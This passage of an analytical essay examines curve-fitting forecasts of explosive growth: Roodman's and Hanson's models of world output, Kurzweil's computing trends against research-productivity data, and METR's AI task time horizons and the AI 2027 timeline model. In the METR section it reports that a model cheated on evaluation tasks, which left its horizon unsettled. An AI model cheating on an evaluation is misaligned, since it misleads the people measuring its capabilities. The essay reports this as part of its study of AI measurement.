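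Roodman doubted De Long's method because it applies a relationship from the period when the world was escaping Malthusian limits to the period when it was stuck in them. Maddison's own estimates for earlier dates, published after De Long's, show income per person falling slightly between AD 1 and 1000, from $467 to $453, while De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494.

De Long also multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, because about three-quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He called this adjustment somewhat arbitrary and also published a series without it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots the latter series and describes growth rates as rising roughly in line with the size of the economy, which would put B near 1.

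Roodman built a new series for world output, which rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The starting figure assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year for each of perhaps four million people. Between the few early dates Maddison covers, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. Income per person therefore falls slightly in his series between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death.

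From 10,000 BC to 1700, population in this series grows about 150-fold, while income per person grows only 1.6-fold. So for most of its length, a curve fitted to world output is again fitted to the old population estimates, including the guesses that Guinnane criticised.

### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman's model adds two terms to the growth equation:

growth rate of y = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

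Here y is world output, and δ is a constant rate of loss or gain that does not depend on y. The estimate for δ is slightly negative, as if the world's productive capacity wore out very slowly. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and each one affects later growth by changing y.

To handle shocks at every instant, Roodman used stochastic calculus, the mathematics of randomly moving quantities, which gives a probability for every level of output at each later date. He chose the exact form of the shocks partly because it made the equations solvable, and he admitted that this could misstate how random history has been. When the model is true, his method estimates B more precisely than Kremer's. In simulated histories with a known B, Roodman's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's.

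Fitted to output since 10,000 BC, the model gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles when output multiplies by about 3.5. Roodman shows twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC in an account written for Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed him. Output goes to infinity by 3000 BC in one of them, and has not done so by AD 5000 in others.

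Starting from output in 2019, the equation gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never reaches infinity. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median date for reaching infinity is 2047, with a 95% margin of 16 years either way, assuming the equation is right. The table shows how the date changes with the data.

| Data | B | Median singularity date |
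|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with the oldest figures cut by almost two-thirds | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with the oldest figures nearly tripled | 0.62 | 2043 |
| One million BC to 2019 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| One million BC to 2019, with yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 10,000 BC to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| 10,000 BC to 2000, De Long's series | 0.52 | 2022 |

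Large errors in the ancient figures hardly change the predicted date of the singularity if they are all in the same direction. Recent data affect it much more. With data up to 2000, the preferred series puts the singularity in 2031, but adding data up to 2019 moves it to 2047. The predicted singularity was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

### Where the fit fails

Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, but the model that produced them had already been fitted to the whole record. Roodman also ran a harder test, fitting the model only to data before each date and checking where the next figure fell in the predicted range.

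Output in 1820, after the start of the industrial revolution, was at the 95th percentile of the model's predicted distribution. A miss that large in either direction should happen about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence by itself of a break with the past. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model's fit by then included the earlier surge. If the model were right, any three given observations would all be above the 90th percentile only one time in a thousand.

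Since 1960 the errors have been in the opposite direction, with growth slower and steadier than the model predicts. All of the last four figures, from 1990 onwards, were below its predictions. Consecutive errors in the same direction suggest that the hyperbola has the wrong structure.

The recent errors also explain why the projected date of the singularity keeps receding. A hyperbola with B at 0.55 and 28 years to go implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but the economy had doubled since 2000, an average of about 3.7% a year. The model predicts growth only from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate. Starting the same hyperbola from 3.7% growth moves the singularity to about 2068, and starting from 2.5% moves it to about 2092.

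World output has grown much more slowly since 2019 than the smooth version of Roodman's curve implies. That curve has output rising by almost 70% between 2019 and 2026. At the average pace of the previous two decades, output would have risen by 29%, and the pandemic recession made the actual increase smaller than that.

### What Roodman thinks the projection means

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. He offered the model as an outside view, a forecast based on what usually happened before rather than on the particulars of the present. The inside view, based on those particulars, is that population will level off, poor countries will finish catching up, and world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Psychologists have found that forecasters often do better when they use both, and Roodman did not claim that his outside view should override the inside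 view.

Roodman lists several factors that the equation omits and that would matter as growth became extreme: new ideas take time to spread, people change their behaviour when circumstances change, and production depends on energy and natural resources. To explore the last of these, he simulated an economy that uses up slowly renewing resources as it produces. Output took off as before, but resources then collapsed and output fell to zero.

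He concludes from this that the infinity is a sign of instability. If the long-run pattern continues, there could be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, or a collapse, or some mixture. This claim is much weaker than a predicted date, and the runs of errors undermine it less. It is also much harder to test, since almost any dramatic change in the next century would fit it.

### Hanson's growth eras

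Robin Hanson described the same history as a series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate. Besides the sum of four exponentials, he fitted a version with three, which he preferred, and estimated from the data how abruptly one era gave way to the next. The average error was 1.7%.

| Era | Became dominant | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
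| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

Farming took over quickly, which Hanson thought made sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. Industry took over gradually, since farms and factories helped each other. The model gives the industrial era a doubling time of 6.3 years, while the actual one was about 15. Hanson explains the gap by the slow transition, which reaches its halfway point in the model only in 2020, so the economy had never grown at the model's industrial rate.

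If another era followed and the speed-up were like one of the previous three, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Within six years of becoming noticeable, the new era would multiply output by more than the previous two million years had. The range of doubling times is misleadingly precise, because only two of the three speed-ups occurred within the human economy. For the other, Hanson compared the growth of the hunter economy with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years.

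The forecast also depends heavily on the version of the model. With the sum of four exponentials, the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an early announcement of the work, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years and expected the change within about 50 years. His later *Testing My Growth Model* puts the change within a century or so, with doublings every month or faster.

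The timing is even less certain. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings differently gives 2067 or 2075, and the comparison with animal brains gives 2072 or 2120.

Hanson tested the approach on the past. A sum of four exponentials, fitted only to data up to 1900, predicted that output would multiply by 35 over the twentieth century. In his series it multiplied by 37. The prediction was impressively close for a method based on shape alone, but he chose the number of exponentials knowing how output had grown in the twentieth century. His preferred version did worse, predicting a factor of 22. The actual growth figure is also uncertain, because about half of the 37 comes from De Long's adjustment for new goods, without which output multiplied by 19.

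### Steady acceleration or separate revolutions?

Fitting a smooth hyperbola to world output treats the agricultural and industrial revolutions as small deviations from one long trend. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Garfinkel argued that the rise in growth around the industrial revolution could just as well have been a single transition. He thought different things drove growth in each era. Among foragers, much of it may have come from human evolution. Farmers cleared land, spread crops and livestock to new places, and accumulated draft animals and other capital that people on the move could not keep. Industrial societies had fossil fuels, mass education and organised research.

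If that is right, the growth of farming societies is weak evidence of how industrial societies will grow. Garfinkel also pointed to modern countries that stagnated under bad institutions and then grew rapidly once the institutions changed. Premodern economies may have had many such obstacles, and removing them would speed up growth once, without making further acceleration likely.

Christiano agreed that the early data were poor but thought continuous acceleration, with a lot of random variation, was still the better description. The most reliable figures, those from after 1500, show growth speeding up over several centuries, and a model with a sudden switch between constant growth rates fits them badly. Garfinkel replied that a transition between growth rates could itself take centuries. Some of the early growth also came from the lucky arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

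Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed seven ways in which industrial societies differ from agricultural ones, including energy, transport, education and law. Christiano thought the list supported his view that growth accelerated gradually, because a jump would require all seven to change together. Garfinkel answered that they roughly did, and that some of them caused others. For example, the economic historian Robert Allen argues that expanding trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines.

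Archaeological evidence did not settle the matter. Garfinkel examined population estimates based on radiocarbon dates, which often show a region growing rapidly in a particular millennium. The researchers who made these estimates usually credit intensive farming for the growth. Christiano objected that the surges came at different times and followed different events. Random but continuous growth also produces such surges, and two spliced curves will fit them well after the fact. He suspected that researchers had dated the start of intensive farming by looking for when population began to rise. Garfinkel conceded that he might be right, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data were useless for deciding between the two views.

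Steps and smooth curves are also harder to tell apart than the argument implies. If a small part of the world grows faster than the rest, it has little effect on world growth until it becomes a large share of the total, and then world growth rises quickly. Christiano thought this could explain apparent jumps without a jump in either part.

For a forecaster, the more important question is whether growth in steps would make another acceleration less likely. Roodman replied to Garfinkel that it might not, because Hanson's eras also lead to a singularity. If each era lasts nine doublings and each doubling takes 1/150 as long as in the era before, the industrial era lasts 57 years and the next one about 20 weeks. All the eras after the industrial one, however many there are, fit into less than five months.

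That calculation assumes that new eras will keep arriving on schedule forever, but the human record contains only two transitions. Hanson himself thought an infinite series unreasonable and expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next era. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, accepts that there is no strong reason for the eras to follow any pattern, but thinks a world that has entered a faster era before might do so again. He regards this as somewhat weaker support for explosive growth than a continuous trend would be.

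Christiano summed up what the long record implies about a coming acceleration as "maybe, maybe not", and he did not trust the dates from Roodman's model. He thought growth had tended to accelerate, at irregular intervals, within a few doublings of output. To him, this meant some chance of acceleration in the coming decades, though several decades of slowing growth had also made stagnation more likely. Garfinkel expected less from the historical record, but neither would have used it to set a date.

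### Steady growth in income per person

The dispute is mostly about the centuries before 1800. For the next century, it matters more how income per person has grown since higher incomes stopped leading people to have more children. In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and that rate has shown very little trend. With population growth slowing, total output can keep accelerating only if income per person also accelerates.

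Roodman also fitted his model directly to income per person, using the world average and France, which has long records and has usually been among the richer countries. The fits were poor, with B values of 1.7 and 0.95, and in both cases the median simulated history went to infinity by 6600 BC. Income per person nearly stagnated for thousands of years, rose suddenly and then grew steadily, and one hyperbola cannot fit all three phases.

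Roodman nevertheless thinks steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. The standard model, developed by the economist Robert Solow in the 1950s, produces steady growth only because it assumes that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates. If every input depends on output, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate. Jones argues that steady population growth produces steady growth in ideas, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income kept growing at much the same pace. Roodman concludes that the steady period might be a pause of a century or two.

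A rising share of people doing research, however, could have hidden the effect of slower population growth. If so, steady growth is temporary too, but it is likely to end in a slowdown.

Roodman's theory also relies on the link from output to population, which broke. In his example of an economy with several inputs, part of output goes to creating and sustaining more people. Better technology weakens that effect only slightly, by an amount he describes as arbitrary. His condition for explosive growth is that the inputs' contributions add up to more than 1. Capital, people and skills each contribute 0.3. Technology contributes 1 if a given amount of research spending always buys the same improvement, and less if improvements become more expensive.

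Roodman uses American data since 1930 to estimate how fast research costs are rising, and the result puts technology's contribution at about 0.25. The total is then 1.15, and growth explodes even though ideas are getting much harder to find. But if population no longer responds to output, its contribution of 0.3 drops out, the total falls to about 0.85, and growth does not explode. With the milder rise in research costs that Roodman used for illustration, technology contributes 0.67, and the economy would accelerate even without the population link. The steady income growth of the past century is some evidence against the 0.67 figure.

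A curve fitted to all of history is therefore weak evidence about the next century by itself, because most of its acceleration comes from a time when more output led to more people. It is evidence against treating growth of 2% or 3% a year as a law of nature, since the rate has changed greatly before. If machines came to do the work that additional people once did, the old feedback might return in another form, and the historical B would then be a rough guide to its strength. The curve can't be used to predict when that would happen, because its date of 2047 assumes that the feedback never stopped.

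## Accelerating trends in computing

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has published technology forecasts since the 1980s, argued that computing had accelerated for a century because each generation of machines helped engineers build the next. Like Kremer, he named a feedback loop, and he used it to justify forecasts for specific dates.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the computing speed that $1,000 could buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale exponential growth makes a straight line, but these machines lay on a line that bent upwards. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. Kurzweil called this double-exponential growth and fitted a formula to it, which simplifies to

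calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

Kurzweil expects a "Singularity" around 2045, meaning a time when technology changes too fast for people with unenhanced brains to follow. A double exponential is finite at every date, so this is not a date when the curve becomes infinite, as von Foerster's is.

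The curve runs through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of them. Kurzweil thought that each kind follows an S-curve and that a new kind takes over when the old one flattens. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

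He gave two causes for the acceleration. Engineers use today's computers to design faster ones, and as computing becomes better value, people put more money into improving it.

### What the proposed cause predicts

Kurzweil wrote the argument out as equations, most clearly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

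V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

Together these make W grow by the same percentage every year, as in the growth equation with B = 0. So if computers only help to build better computers, growth is ordinary exponential growth.

To get acceleration, Kurzweil added N, the resources devoted to computing, and assumed that they grow exponentially:

dW/dt = c2 × N × V

The growth rate of W is now proportional to N, so it compounds at the same rate as N. Kurzweil writes that better computers attract the extra money, but in his equations N rises over time whether or not computers improve. If N had instead risen as a power of V, the result would have been a hyperbola, with a singularity at a finite date. Kurzweil rejected hyperbolic equations because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite matter and energy, and because the data looked like a double exponential. He also derived the double exponential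 from a network effect that adds W × log W to the growth of knowledge. He used the shape of the curve to choose between mechanisms, so it cannot also count as evidence for the one he chose.

Kurzweil did not measure any of the model's constants (c1, c2, etc.), and the numbers in his formula come from the fit to the 49 machines. But someone could have checked one consequence of the model. In the fitted formula the growth rate compounds at about 1.2% a year, so N must have grown by 1.2% a year too. *The Singularity Is Near* puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. Going back a century at 1.2% a year gives roughly $300 billion, at a time when computing meant mechanical calculators. Spending must have grown much faster than that. In Kurzweil's model, progress should then have accelerated much more than it did, so something was absorbing most of the extra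 effort.

### How strong was the acceleration?

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, could not find the sources for a later version of Kurzweil's chart. Its paper *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) instead added recent machines to a collection of historical data by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, and found that computation per dollar was still growing exponentially.

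Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, had already tested the same collection for acceleration. The collection contains six series: storage per unit of volume, bandwidth and calculations per second, and the same three per dollar. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only record-setting machines to reduce the effect of gaps in the data on ordinary machines.

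Koh and Magee had treated all six trends as exponential. Nagy and colleagues fitted a family of curves equivalent to the growth equation, in which B could be positive, zero or negative, and allowed successive errors to be correlated. B was positive and statistically significant in every series.

They then compared four shapes: an exponential, a hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two exponentials joined at a break. They scored each on fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two joined exponentials scored best in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to rank the three accelerating shapes. The singularity dates from the hyperbolas were too uncertain to use. Another study of computing speed, by the economist William Nordhaus, had found one major break around the Second World War, which is closer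 to a step than to steady acceleration.

The acceleration was also slight compared with the progress. By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 bought about 250 trillion times as much computation in 2000 as in 1900, but the growth rate was only 3.4 times higher. That gives an average feedback exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.55 in Roodman's fit to world output.

Nagy and colleagues warned that a curve that fits past data well may not forecast well. They also proposed a cause of acceleration, in which an innovation arrives only once engineers have met many separate requirements. Their model produces growth that is faster than exponential, exponential or slower, depending on one parameter, and they took that parameter's value from the same data. The model therefore offers a possible explanation for acceleration but does not predict it.

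The world's total computing capacity also appears to have grown faster than exponentially. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) cites estimates by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. These figures do not show that the technology itself was improving faster, because total capacity also rises when people buy more computers.

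### Eighteen times as many researchers

Kurzweil had not measured how much research it took to keep computers improving. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) measured this for Moore's law. Kremer had adopted Jones's idea production function.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats Moore's law as steady growth in chip density of 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. It measures research effort by adding up research spending by about 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers, then dividing by the earnings of skilled workers. The result, the number of researchers the money could have hired, rose 18-fold. If each researcher had kept adding the same percentage to chip density, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. The growth rate stayed the same, so each researcher's contribution fell to about an eighteenth of what it had been, an average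 decline of 6.8% a year.

The figure of 18 depends on whose research one counts. In the 2017 working version, Bloom and colleagues got 8 with a narrow definition of semiconductor research and 26 with a broad one. Some of the decline in productivity may come from researchers duplicating one another's work. When Bloom and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that doubling the number of researchers raises output by only about 70%, productivity still fell 5.1% a year.

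Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant percentage growth is an odd standard for judging researchers. Chips were by then some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so doubling their density again was a far larger step than the first doubling, and it is hardly surprising that it took more people. This is a reasonable objection to calling ideas "harder" to find, but constant percentage growth is the right standard for judging Kurzweil's loop, because his simple equations predict it without any increase in resources.

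Bloom and colleagues summarised the decline by applying Jones's equation to chip density, with ψ set to 1, so that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. They wrote β for 1 − φ, and a higher β means that progress becomes harder more quickly. They estimated β at 0.2 for Moore's law, so each doubling of density cut the percentage growth that one researcher could produce by about 13%. That is mild compared with the American economy as a whole, for which they estimated a β above 3.

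Yet even a mild decline has a large effect over 21 doublings. The equation implies that if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, chip density would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, and by then would have been doubling only every eight years. In fact, it rose about three-million-fold and was still doubling every two years.

These estimates already include any help from computers. Engineers in 2014 had far better design software than engineers in 1971, and any benefit from it would have raised measured research productivity, which still fell. Better tools alone were not enough to keep growth steady, let alone accelerate it, and the industry kept Moore's law going by spending more on research.

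Kurzweil could reply that the extra spending was part of his loop, since better computers attracted it. Bloom and colleagues similarly attribute the spending to demand for better chips, which grew fast enough to make the research worth paying for even as its productivity fell. Including the spending makes the loop stronger, but from 1971 to 2014 better tools and more money together still produced steady growth in chip density rather than acceleration.

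He could also reply that returns are bound to fall within one kind of hardware and will recover with the next. Data on integrated circuits alone cannot rule that out. But his equations don't include such a recovery, and on his curve computing accelerated through the same decades.

The loop was weak mainly because computers did so little of the research. With β at 0.2, growth would have accelerated if research effort had risen in proportion to chip density, as it might if the chips were doing the research. But effort rose 18-fold while density rose three-million-fold. Kurzweil never estimated how much a given improvement in computers speeds up the design of better ones, which he needed to know to forecast from his loop. Without that estimate, his account is compatible with growth that slows, stays steady or accelerates.

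### The forecasts and the current rate

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil forecast that a supercomputer would match the human brain by 2010. He put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The fastest machine in November 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, reached 2.6 × 10^15 on the standard benchmark, and the first to pass 2 × 10^16 was Tianhe-2, in June 2013. An error of three years is respectable, but this was a weak test of computation per dollar because a government can make a supercomputer faster by spending more on it.

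The better test is how much computing $1,000 would buy. In 2001 Kurzweil expected it to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. The 2005 appendix kept the date but lowered the figure to 10^16. Letters from Prometheus found that the outcome was two orders of magnitude short, even on Kurzweil's own data.

Figures from the research group Epoch AI also show that the forecast was too high. In early 2023, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 7 × 10^13 eight-bit operations per second, less than a hundredth of the forecast. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would change this result by less than a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the miss comes from the assumed acceleration. If Kurzweil had kept growth at his formula's rate for 2000, he would have forecast 1.4 × 10^15 operations per second.

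Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), reports slower growth than the formula required. He writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. The formula predicts a rise of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. The book's main chart, which starts in 1939, shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth. Kurzweil still explains the trend by each advance making the next one easier to design. His simple loop predicts exponential growth, so this explanation fits a straight line better than it fit the double exponential, but he would still have to account for the growing research effort.

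The most recent growth is slower still. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Kurzweil's formula predicts a doubling every eleven months or less. A comparison over a longer period also gives a doubling every 1.7 years, as Nvidia's GB300 chip, on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016.

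If growth continues at 49% a year, $1,000 will buy 10^16 eight-bit operations per second in about 2036, thirteen years later than forecast. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records another forecast from the 2005 book, that $1,000 would buy 10^17 operations per second in the early 2030s. At the same growth rate, that would happen in about 2042.

Within those three years, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who fitted a curve to those twelve quarters alone could have found strong acceleration, even though the cause was a single new product line.

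## The length of tasks that AI agents can complete

Performance per dollar measures how much computing power AI developers can buy, but not what their systems can do with it. METR's time horizon measures what AI agents can do by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that they complete with a 50% success rate. Forecasters soon began to extrapolate its trend, and some projected faster-than-exponential growth.

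### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals in these fields, times them on each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours rather than two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempt each task, and that METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without usable timings.

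AI agents get the same instructions as the humans, and a program scores their work. METR runs each agent six times on every task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The number a reflects the agent's ability, and b how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon both sides of the equation equal zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). If the odds of success halve with each doubling of length, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes two-thirds of one-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks.

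METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that agents usually finish several times faster than humans when they succeed. People often mistake the horizon for the time an agent can work unattended. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

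The people METR times have little background knowledge of each task, so a two-hour task is more like two hours' work for a new employee than for an experienced one. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, put them 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software, and at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

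### From seven months to four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. The trend might have accelerated since 2024.

In January 2026 METR removed some flawed tasks and added longer ones, for a total of 228. With the new tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023. The old tasks had given almost the same figure for the whole record, but 165.3 days since 2023. About half of the apparent speed-up therefore appeared only when METR changed the tasks. The uncertainty range of the old estimate since 2023, 129 to 211 days, includes the new estimate.

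*METR Time Horizons* put the recent growth in task length at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, and predicted that this pace would be temporary. It attributed the faster pace to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the computing budget, it can no longer grow much faster than the budget itself. The essay predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027.

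One forecast that allowed for only a little acceleration soon looked too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts a January 2026 prediction that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, compared with the slightly less than 20 hours implied by the trend since 2019. The next month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered the prediction much too conservative, though METR's margin of error for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

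The margin was so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that estimates above that length are unreliable. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

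METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot. Models did worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

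### Which curve fits best?

METR compared several curves using data up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Much of the evidence for a speed-up is newer than that test, but it doesn't clearly favour a faster-than-exponential curve. The table compares estimates for several models with two curves, both drawn through the estimates for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon doubles every 4.6 months on the first curve, while on the second the first doubling takes 6.4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

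| AI system | Date | Estimated horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes (matched) | 4 minutes (matched) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 5.0 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 8.4 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours (matched) | 12 hours (matched) |
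| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours | 24 hours | 39 hours |
| | End of 2026 | | about 60 hours | about 270 hours |

The steepening curve comes closer to the two models in the middle, but METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5, from 1.8 to 20.4 hours, easily includes both curves. By the end of 2026 the curves differ more than fourfold, and the steepening one goes to infinity in mid-2028. That gap would be enough to choose between them if METR could measure such long horizons precisely, but for GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to score cheating changed the result 24-fold.

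Growth over a few months is even harder to estimate. In the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the central estimate of the time horizon doubled every two and a half months. The doubling time was five months if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its estimated range, and about five weeks if it was at the top.

Errors in timing the humans matter less for the long-run trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, although a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. The analysis could not rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time. The METR author who wrote in January 2026 passed on a similar concern from a colleague.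 Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so an error in those estimates could create or hide acceleration in 2025.

The same proportional increase in task length may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an AI's ability improved at a constant rate, its horizon would grow faster when it entered the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down when it left. This might explain some of the fast growth after GPT-4, but not the growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already above that range.

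Overall, the data favour an exponential that became faster sometime after 2023 over a single exponential for the whole period. They are compatible with continued steepening, but a forecaster needs some other reason to expect it.

### The steepening curve in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying model forecast when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolated the trend in METR's 80% horizon until the horizon was long enough for such a system. Nikola Jurkovic set the required horizon at a month and a half of human work, and Eli Lifland set it at ten years.

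The median settings started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. In one branch the doubling time then stayed constant. In another, to which the forecasters gave a probability of between 40% and 45%, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The time needed for infinitely many such doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, or around the end of 2028. The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, turned the rule into an equation for the horizon at any date. With these settings it is

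horizon after t months = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

which is the hyperbola from the growth equation, with B at about 0.15. The starting horizon only multiplies the result and does not affect the date at which it becomes infinite. The table shows how many months each branch takes to reach the two forecasters' thresholds from different starting points, taking a month of work as 167 hours and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

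| Starting horizon | 1.5 months of work, steepening | 10 years of work, steepening | 1.5 months of work, constant doubling | 10 years of work, constant doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 29.3 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 73.3 |
| 15 seconds | 36.6 | 40.7 | 71.4 | 99.9 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 44.6 | 44.8 | 206 | 234 |

On the steepening branch, an AI that starts with tasks 60 billion times shorter reaches Jurkovic's threshold only 15 months later. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, ran the full simulation, which also varies the doubling time and includes the other branches, with the 15-nanosecond start. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

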